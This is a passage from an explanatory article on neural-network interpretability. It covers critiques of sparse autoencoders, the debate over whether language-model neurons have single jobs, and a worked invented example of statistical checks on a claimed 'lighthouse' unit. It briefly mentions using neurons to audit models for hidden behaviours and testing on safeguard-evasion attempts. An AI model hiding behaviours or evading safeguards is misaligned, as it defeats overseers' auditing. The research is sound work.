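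The Golden Gate Bridge feature is hard to explain without training, because nothing in random weights would make a model respond similarly to a Greek sentence about the bridge and a photograph of it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made the autoencoder partly random. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These features scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

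Partly random directions can still learn. Under this rule, a direction that starts at right angles to a meaningful one can turn until their similarity is 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the autoencoder explained only 58% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 85% after full training and 79% under the looser rule. Training therefore improved the autoencoder, but the interpretability score barely reflected this. The score was based on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not, so it rarely tested near misses.

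Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%, though all explained about 71% of the variance. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself.

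### How a narrower feature takes over some cases

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found features that miss some cases of their concept because a narrower feature activates instead, which they call absorption. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, one feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on the word "short", and a feature for that word activated instead.

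The sparsity penalty makes this likely. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions s and t, each of length 1. Its activation for the word "short" is then s + t, which an autoencoder can rebuild in two ways.

| Solution | Features active for "short" | Rebuilding error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | s with activation 1, t with activation 1 | 0 | 2λ |
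| Absorbed | (s + t)/√2 with activation √2 | 0 | 1.41λ |

Both solutions rebuild the activation perfectly and are identical for every S word except "short", where the second has a lower training loss. Training therefore tends to produce a "short" feature that includes "starts with S", and a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data in which a broad feature was present 25% of the time and a narrower one 5% of the time, always together with the broad one. The autoencoder's unit for the broad feature missed every case in which the narrow one was also present, so it detected only 80% of the broad feature's occurrences. Because its precision was perfect, anyone who checked only the examples that activated it would find no mistakes.

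The language model itself still had the information. When asked for the first letter of "short", it depended far more on the "short" feature than on any other. Once the researchers took the "starts with S" direction out of that feature, removing the rest had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds made by others, and found more of it in larger and sparser ones. None of the Gemma autoencoders had single features that identified first letters as well as a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. A researcher who needs to catch every case of deception, for example, therefore cannot assume that a feature with a convincing label will catch them all.

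### Different features from the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in another, choosing the pairing with the highest overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its counterpart's.

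Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Shared features were easier to describe on average, but some unshared features, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, also had good descriptions.

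Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty shared more features with one another than TopK autoencoders did. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller autoencoders of the sparsity-penalty kind, had found more than 90% of features in common.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another autoencoder. This result is compatible with the lower figures because they used a different model and smaller autoencoders, and required only the decoder directions to match. Many features reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

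Removing unstable features damaged the reconstructed activations much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions were more often about fragments of words. Unstable features from different autoencoders covered much the same part of the activation space, although the individual features differed.

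A feature that appears in only one autoencoder can still respond reliably to its concept. But before claiming that the model itself has a unit for that concept, a researcher should check that the feature reappears in autoencoders trained with other random seeds.

### Features and neurons on current evidence

Direct comparisons have mostly favoured features. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and Claude 3 Opus predicted activations from descriptions significantly better for the features. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) also describes features as more specific and interpretable than neurons. It objects to scoring features by written descriptions, because a person may recognise what activates a feature without being able to put it into words.

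Heap, Korznikov and their colleagues compared features with other features, not with neurons, so their random controls do not cancel this advantage. The controls do weaken the inference that a feature that is easy to describe is a concept the model learned. Making autoencoders larger will not necessarily help. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) notes that larger autoencoders reconstruct activations better and have more interpretable features, but problems such as absorption arise as they grow.

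Features are also less separate from neurons than contrasting the two suggests. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues checked, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, which they considered weak. But in a simulation described in the online critique, the best match among unrelated random signals stayed below 0.02, so 0.3 is far more than chance would produce.

Current evidence supports preferring features over neurons when the aim is a unit whose strong activations fit a short description. It does not show that features detect more cases of their concepts than the best neurons do. The advantage also may not extend to explaining a model's behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that neurons can do this with about as few units as features, and it recommends that every new method of learning features be compared with neurons.

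## The claim that most language-model neurons have one job

Researchers turned from neurons to learned features because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Their standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, gives the usual interpretation, that the neuron happened to end up with two unrelated features.

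*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, introduced the idea of superposition to the field by describing a circuit, a group of connected neurons, in the same network. In this circuit, a signal for cars appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, and that later neurons could detect this combination.

A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different breed of dog with an activation of 1, and a car activates all three. A later neuron could compute

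activation = max(0, a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 2)

where the a's are the three activations. One dog gives 0 and a car gives 1. The three neurons can therefore carry a fourth concept, as long as all three breeds rarely appear together.

Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, argued in an October 2026 essay that they had misread both examples. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Its main claim is that researchers can understand most neurons in image and language models directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder.

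### V shapes and front views

Gao (2026) describes in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* how Cammarata's team reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron. They looked at the inputs that raised its activation most and those that lowered it most. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat raised it, and round things lowered it, so they concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. They attribute the whiskers and fur in the older optimised images to the training photographs, which included so many cats and dogs that the search for a high activation drifted towards them.

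The new label predicts responses to things that are neither cats nor cars, which the old one did not. But the team chose the new label after seeing the pictures, and many objects contain a V somewhere. The evidence would be stronger if people marked V shapes in random photographs without knowing the neuron's activations. The round things are also weaker evidence than the V shapes of what the network uses, because InceptionV1 replaces negative values with zero before passing them on.

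The team also reinterpreted the dog neurons as detectors of things that face the camera and look symmetrical. On this account, a car seen from the front activates them for the same reason that a dog's face does. The team traced the car signal through the network, cutting connections to see what changed, and found that it continued into both the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs.

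Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons, unlike in the example above. This is stronger evidence than a new label, because superposition helps a network only if something recovers the stored concept. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind, but that is weaker evidence because it depends on how hard people have looked.

### The same network with a better design

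In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. Under the superposition hypothesis, neurons respond to several concepts because the network has too few neurons to give each concept its own. The retrained network had no more neurons and just as much to learn, so a shortage alone cannot explain why the original neurons were hard to interpret.

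He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds.

Gao describes a more extreme test in which the team cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, and replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. Two others responded to circles.

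This may be a mild test of superposition, because curves are common in photographs and Elhage and colleagues' tiny network used superposition only for features that were usually absent. A small layer can also stay interpretable by dropping less important features, so it matters what the ten neurons can no longer distinguish.

Part of the improvement also comes from the team's new method for optimising images, which keeps the search close to the way real photographs activate the network. Gao reports that it made even the original InceptionV1 much easier to interpret. As with earlier methods, the constraints that make the images clearer may also create some of what a viewer sees.

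### Neurons that branch

Cammarata explains neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated jobs.

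Gao gives an illustration of a neuron whose responses extend from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, then to round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Each step makes sense, although rapeseed and broccoli look like an odd pair.

The difficulty is that a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things. A researcher free to choose the steps could probably link cats to cars through things with headlights or shining eyes. Training records help because they show whether the neuron acquired its responses in the order of the chain. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, followed the least interpretable neurons he could find, and reports that their responses spread to reasonably related things. It would be more convincing to predict from a half-trained network what a neuron will respond to next, or to ask people to find chains for real neurons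 and for random mixtures of their responses without telling them which were which.

If neurons branch, the things that share a neuron show something about how the network organises its knowledge, whereas superposition would make the grouping close to arbitrary. In either case, a neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" does not detect only one of them.

### What the 90% figure counts

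From preliminary checks of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, often with small related branches. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. InceptionV1's neurons cannot output negative values, but those in many recent language models can. Such a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, after passing g through a function called SiLU:

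activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so it acts as a gate that is open when g is positive.

| g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

The neuron can thus respond strongly at two opposite poles, and each may have its own job. Counting the poles separately is reasonable because they send opposite signals to later layers. But if 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

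The figure also depends on which activations the researcher ignores as too weak. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Cammarata says that including weak activations tends to add related things rather than make the neuron incomprehensible. Looking only at strong activations in small samples, he estimates that about 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures.

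The claim also depends on what counts as one job, for example whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. Some apparent second jobs came from the tool. It analyzed the *Titanic* neuron using only the preceding text, so it didn't show that the neuron often fired when the next word was "boat". Cammarata warns against relying on a single score and thinks it is more important to know why things share a neuron.

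In 2023, his project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable, even by its loosest measure. The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, tools and standards, so the difference between them does not measure how much more interpretable neurons have become.

### Most activations hardly matter

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, reports the measurements that his essay mostly lacks. The team tested three properties that are easy to confuse, as some made-up neurons show.

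| What the neuron does | Rarely active | Easy to describe | One concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires only for cats and for oil prices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fires only for one rare pattern that has no name | Yes | No | Yes |
| Follows how formal a text is, at every word | No | Yes | Yes |

The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called the router selects a few experts for each token. For every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting the next token, rose by 2.9%.

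If the loss was 2.00 before, for instance, it rose to about 2.06, and the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token fell by about 6%. This is a small average effect for removing so much, but particular abilities can still be damaged more than the average suggests, as with AlexNet's bed unit.

Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. This gives some support to Cammarata's choice to focus on strong activations, but it does not show that the strong activations concern one thing, since the first neuron in the table would pass the same test.

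*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The test kept the strongest activations for each token, set the rest to zero and looked for the smallest share of activations that held the rise in loss to 2.9% or less. In all four model families without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

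The number of neurons still rose, because the larger models have so many more of them.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to understand a large model neuron by neuron. If 3% of the 286,000 neurons were not understood, in line with Cammarata's estimate for a different model, that would leave about 8,600 unexplained neurons for every token. But the count doesn't show how many jobs each neuron has. A model could need many neurons because each does something narrow.

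The 92.2% figure also leaves out the "shared expert", a group of neurons that is active for every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. They kept 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, or 7.8%. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai put the share at about 18%, which fits a shared expert of 512 neurons:

(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%

When they ranked all of these neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. The neurons are still sparse by this measure, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

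### The router's part in selectivity

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only numbers to a certain expert, a neuron there that fires on calendar years will look like a year detector. The same neuron might also fire on half the words in a poem if it received them, but the router sends those words to other experts.

In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens into groups. The team has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. The problem may be smaller there because that model's choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

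In normal use, the neuron receives only what the router sends, so the router and the neuron together may detect years quite well, but it would be a mistake to claim that the neuron detects them alone.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora and colleagues measured sparsity in another sense, as the size of the circuit for a given task. They found that neurons can explain a model's behaviour with about as few units as learned features can. Researchers had generally expected neuron circuits to be much larger than feature circuits, because each concept would be spread over many neurons. Arora and colleagues closed the gap by changing how they looked for the circuits.

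A small circuit shows that a few neurons account for most of a model's performance on one task, but not whether those neurons have other jobs, because the task may involve only one of their jobs. For example, a neuron that responds to both cats and oil prices could be part of a circuit for naming animals.

### How well descriptions predict a neuron

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe each neuron in words. A language model that read a description could then distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Comparison with random text tests the general subject of a description much better than its details, as it did for the automated descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons.

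Precision could also be low if the neuron seldom fires. If it fires in one passage in a thousand, and the predictions are right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, only about 2% of the predicted firings will be correct.

A second test measured how well a description captures a neuron's effect on the model's predictions. The researchers switched the neuron off, which damaged the predictions, then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The measure is more useful than a plain correlation because it counts errors only to the extent that they affect the model. But a simulation might do fairly well by supplying a typical value at roughly the right moments, so the fair comparison is with a constant value or with another neuron's description.

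The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that they had found something that activates each neuron, but, as with optimised images, it doesn't show what else activates it.

### Modes instead of meanings

Tigges and colleagues studied how many jobs a neuron has by tracing which earlier neurons caused each of its activations and which later neurons those activations affected. They grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for the overwhelming share of their effect.

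One of their examples is a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. It counts as a Colorado neuron if judged by its effect on the model, but not if it must respond only to Colorado. Someone who used it to search for mentions of Colorado would have to deal with false alarms from tornadoes.

A mode is also different from a concept. Two unrelated subjects can fall into the same mode if the model processes them through the same connections, and a single subject can fall into two modes. Tigges and colleagues chose this approach because they think two apparent meanings may be one computation, but they accept that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic."

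Tigges and colleagues also include random-direction baselines, which BERT's neurons had failed to beat. Unlike BERT's neurons, the ones they studied each have their own gate, so there is more reason to expect single neurons to be special.

### One output for unrelated inputs

Shone and Dunlap, who did their work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, judge neurons by their output. When a neuron fires, it adds

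activation × w

to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector w is the neuron's own and never changes. To translate it into words, they used the "J-lens", which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the words the model goes on to produce.

One study of language models found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts together in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. If two unrelated features shared a neuron through superposition, the neuron would tend to add some of both whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. The low figure is evidence against that kind of sharing. In CLIP, however, Gandelsman and colleagues found that single neurons' contributions often combined unrelated concepts.

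A neuron can have one output and still respond to very different inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron makes the word "John" more likely both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its strong activations are negative, so it adds −w, the direction that corresponds to "John". The name does not appear in the automated description of what activates the neuron, which Choi and colleagues' system generated.

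This neuron is polysemantic in the texts that activate it but has one job in its output. As a detector, it fails the test of exclusiveness because it fires for both a saint and a piece of software. Its one job may also be to promote a word rather than a concept, since the saint and the software share only a name. One could test this by checking whether the neuron also makes "Juan" or "Jean" more likely in prompts about the saint in other languages.

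The 1% figure depends on how well the J-lens translates vectors into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages its estimates over many positions in text, some noisy enough to distort the average. They built an improved version that mostly discards these positions. Noise could hide a neuron's second concept or create a false one, so it is unclear whether it would raise or lower the figure.

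A vector may also have different effects at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. A neuron also adds the same vector at varying strengths, so one label may not cover everything it does. But because Hewitt trained the vector to behave this way, the result shows that such vectors are possible, not that ordinary neurons use them.

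A fact can depend on many neurons, even when we know what each one contributes. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. In neuroscience terms, this is a distributed code whose individual neurons have their own meanings.

### Replies and open disagreements

The essay drew both praise and sharp criticism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people so far understand under 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. His estimate can be true even if most neurons have good descriptions, because knowing what each neuron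 responds to does not explain what the neurons compute together.

Researchers also disagree about where superposition occurs. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), published at Anthropic three months before Shone and Dunlap's article, still starts from the premise that a neuron contributes to several features, depending on context. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Every layer has to use the residual stream, so the need to save space is greater there. Linsefors argues that if both used superposition, the overlapping signals would produce too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

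If Linsefors is right, neurons could each have one job while much of what passes between them mixes several concepts. A researcher could then label a neuron correctly and still find it hard to trace how its signal reaches the neurons that use it.

Another criticism concerns the texts on which the results depend. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers want to understand models largely to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so a description has to work on unfamiliar inputs. The post proposes testing neurons on gibberish, rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests judging a description by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

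The BERT neuron's label changed with the dataset, so these descriptions may also depend on the text used to produce them. A collection of 10 billion tokens is much broader than a set of questions from Quora, but unusual inputs may still be too rare in it to affect a description.

Neurons can also be useful outside everyday prose. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their outputs. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. However, a neuron that is useful for detection can still respond to more than one thing.

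The critic has proposed the broader tests but not run them. No one has independently checked the 90% estimate either. By the end of November 2026, inneratom-ai had announced a labelling study to test it but had not published the results.

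## Testing a new claim step by step

Suppose a researcher screens the 10,000 units in one layer of an image classifier and reports that one detects lighthouses. This unit and its results are invented to show how the tests from the earlier cases work together.

Before testing the unit, the researcher writes down what counts as a lighthouse (a tower built to carry a light for ships) and what counts as a pass. Here the unit must respond to at least 70% of lighthouses and at most 1% of other pictures. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, explains that when such numbers are set early, a claim that misses them "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". If the unit turns out to respond to towers in general, the claim that it detects towers is a new one and needs new data.

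### The best of 10,000 noise units

The researcher shows the network 50 pictures of lighthouses and 50 other pictures. A unit's score is the difference between its average activations for the two groups, divided by how much that difference would typically vary by chance. The best unit scores 12.9.

Now imagine that all 10,000 units produce pure noise. Their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any one unit has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above 3.72, but with 10,000 units, one of them will do so on average. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, give a close approximation for the average highest score among n independent units:

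highest score ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.56/n)

Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the score that exceeds a share q of all scores on the bell curve. For 10,000 units, the exact average highest score is 3.85. If the researcher also tries 100 concepts on every unit, the million comparisons raise that average to 4.86.

The best noise unit's score on those 100 pictures is entirely due to luck. That luck doesn't affect its score on new pictures, so its expected score on them is 0. A unit that responds to lighthouses loses only the part of its score that came from luck.

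### Circular analysis

An analysis is circular when it uses the same data to select a unit and to measure how good it is. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed how badly this can mislead in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). They used brain scans of people who judged whether pictured objects were animate or, in another task, pleasant. They first used all the data to select small blocks of brain tissue whose activity differed between conditions. Then they trained a program on half the data and tested it on the other half. The program identified both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy.

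Replacing the scans with random numbers gave equivalent results. Keeping the test half out of the selection reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained significant. Splitting the data therefore doesn't help if the selection has already used both halves.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of the 134 brain-scanning papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They do not think all 57 papers reached wrong conclusions, because some distortions are small and some main claims do not depend on the distorted result. They also warn against circular analysis of electrode recordings, in which researchers pick out responsive cells and then analyse them further with the same data.

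The simplest remedy is to test the unit on held-out data, meaning data that wasn't used to choose it. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, recommend either this or fixing the selection criteria in advance. The lighthouse unit scores 11.8 on 100 new pictures, whereas a score near 0 would have refuted the claim.

A second remedy is to randomly reassign the label "lighthouse" among the 100 screening pictures and repeat the whole search, including the choice of the best unit. In 1,000 such shuffles, the best score is never above 5.6. Even 20 shuffles can be enough. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains, a result that beats all B shuffles has a p-value of 1/(B + 1), which is below the usual 5% limit when B is 20.

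Shuffling is harder with brain cells because their firing can drift during a session. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 study in which 70% of the mouse neurons tested correlated with the price of cryptocurrency because both changed slowly. If most of the lighthouses come early in a session and the electrode gradually loses a cell, the cell will seem to respond more to lighthouses. The article recommends redrawing the whole session's order using the random rule that produced the original. Some researchers instead shift the recording in time relative to the labels, but a reviewer of *Insights in neuronal tuning* warns that this is not always safe.

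The third remedy is to correct for the number of units. To keep the chance of even one false discovery at 5%, the researcher can divide 5% by 10,000, which raises the required score from 1.64 to about 4.4. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Parts of its brain seemed to respond when they analyzed the scans without such a correction.

This correction is strict for someone who wants a list of promising units and can accept a few mistakes. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead limits the share of false discoveries to 10%, and reports 129 learned features. The limit applies to the average over repeated studies, so more than 10% of any one list may be false. AI researchers have no standard method yet, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists testing frameworks for screening thousands of neurons as something statisticians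 could still contribute.

So far, the researcher can say that the unit responds more to lighthouses than to a mixture of other pictures.

### Rates on a realistic mix

Half of the screening pictures showed lighthouses, which are much rarer in ordinary collections. The researcher therefore uses a separate sample to set a threshold that 0.5% of pictures without lighthouses exceed, then applies it to 100,000 new photographs drawn at random from a large collection. The unit responds to 160 of the 200 lighthouses and to 499 of the 99,800 other pictures. Its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 0.5%, so it passes. Because lighthouses are rare, its precision is low, and only 24% of the photographs it responds to show one.

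If the hit rate had been 5%, it would have been wrong to say that the unit "detects" lighthouses, even if its strongest responses were all to lighthouses. The random sample matters too. Oikarinen and colleagues compared ways of scoring labels on neurons whose concept they already knew. They measured how well each method ranked right labels above wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation averaged 0.88 on ordinary samples, but only 0.66 when half of the examples were ones that activated the neuron strongly.

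The tests so far support the claim that, at this threshold, the unit responds to 80% of the lighthouse photographs and 0.5% of the other photographs in this collection.

### Towers, coasts and beams of light

A random sample contains few of the pictures most likely to trigger the unit by mistake, so the researcher collects 200 new pictures of each kind of near miss. The table shows how often the unit responds to them and what those rates imply for the 100,000 photographs.

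| What the picture shows | Response rate | Number in the collection | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 80% | 200 | 160 |
| Other tower by the sea | 45% | 300 | 135 |
| Tower inland | 12% | 2,000 | 240 |
| Coast without a tower | 3% | 3,000 | 90 |
| Beam of light | 1% | 400 | 4 |
| Anything else | 0.03% | 94,100 | 30 |

Coastal towers are more likely than other non-lighthouses to activate the unit, but inland towers cause more false alarms in total because they are more common. The researcher can keep the claim that the unit detects lighthouses, but not the claim that it detects only lighthouses. If coastal towers had activated the unit as often as lighthouses did, the researcher would have had to drop "lighthouse" and test "coastal tower" as a new claim.

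A related mistake is to present something already known as a discovery. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that this has affected more than 3,000 studies in that field over a decade, and recommends comparing each proposed discovery with a benchmark model built from existing knowledge. In this example, the benchmark could predict the unit's response just from whether a picture contains a tower and the sea. It would predict the same response to lighthouses as to other coastal towers, so it cannot explain the difference between 80% and 45%.

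### Drawings and words

After the researcher covers any writing in the drawings, the unit responds to 64 of 100 drawings of lighthouses and to 1% of other drawings. It responds to the written word "lighthouse" in only one of 50 typefaces, and just as rarely to "lightweight".

The researcher can say that the unit responds to lighthouses in photographs and, less reliably, in drawings. If it had not responded to the drawings, the claim would have covered only photographs. Because it did not respond to the word "lighthouse", the researcher cannot claim that it represents the concept regardless of form.

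Neuroscientists sometimes call a cell a "concept cell" without testing its response to words. *Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task* uses the term for cells whose firing differs significantly between pictures and is highest for one of them. The paper explains that it means only visually selective cells, and that the researchers did not test written or spoken names. A reader who saw only the term might assume that the cells had also been tested with names.

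### Weaker activations

The researcher then divides the 100,000 photographs into bands that cover the whole range of activations. People label a sample from each band without knowing which band it came from, and the researcher estimates the totals from their labels.

| Activation | Pictures | Lighthouses | Share showing lighthouses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 15 | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| 5 to 15 | 579 | 100 | 17% |
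| Above 0, below 5 | 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 89,341 | 10 | 0.01% |

The earlier threshold was an activation of 5. Most of the pictures with activations above 15 show lighthouses, but most of those between 5 and 15 show other towers. If lighthouses had also been a minority above 15, the label would have been wrong for the unit's strongest responses too. The claim now has to be that strong activations usually mean a lighthouse and moderate ones usually mean some other tower.

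### A second collection

The researcher keeps the same threshold and tests the unit on 50,000 travel photographs from a different source. The unit responds to 190 of the 250 photographs of lighthouses (76%) and to 448 of the others (0.9%), so it still passes. But about a third of the false alarms are photographs of minarets, which were almost absent from the first collection.

The claim would have failed if the hit rate had fallen sharply, or if minarets had activated the unit as reliably as lighthouses. Neither happened, so the researcher can extend the claim to both collections and add that minarets activate the unit less reliably. Lighthouses and minarets often have a gallery near the top, so the unit may partly respond to galleries. The researcher thought of this explanation only after seeing the pictures, and would need to test it on new ones.

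### Untrained networks and random directions

The researcher now repeats the whole search in 20 copies of the network with random weights. For each copy's best unit, the researcher again sets the threshold so that 0.5% of other pictures exceed it. None of these units responds to more than 12% of lighthouses, compared with 80% for the trained network's unit. If they had come close to 80%, the researcher could not conclude that training produced the unit.

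*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that some effects are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network, so shuffling the labels cannot replace testing against a randomised network. It also suggests randomising only part of a network. For example, if the researcher randomises only the unit's own layer and an equally good lighthouse unit still appears, the earlier layers already separate lighthouses from other things.

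For the random-direction baseline, the researcher replaces the 10,000 units with 10,000 random mixtures of them, selects the best mixture the same way, and repeats this 99 times. The best mixture never responds to more than 46% of lighthouses. If mixtures had done as well as the unit, the researcher would have no reason to single it out. The researcher can now say that training produced the unit, and that it responds to lighthouses more reliably than arbitrary mixtures.

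### Deletion against matched units

The tests so far don't show that the network uses the unit, so the researcher replaces the unit's activation with its average for pictures without lighthouses. The network's accuracy on lighthouses falls from 88% to 71%, while its accuracy on other categories falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

The researcher does the same to 100 other units that are active about as often and as strongly. Accuracy on lighthouses never falls by more than two points. The units are matched on activity because very active units may have larger effects regardless of what they respond to. Niediek and colleagues took a similar precaution in a sleep study, comparing concept cells with 200 unresponsive cells that had similar firing rates.

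Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against the common mistake of concluding that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one but not in the other. The researcher should therefore compare the 17-point drop directly with the drops for the matched units.

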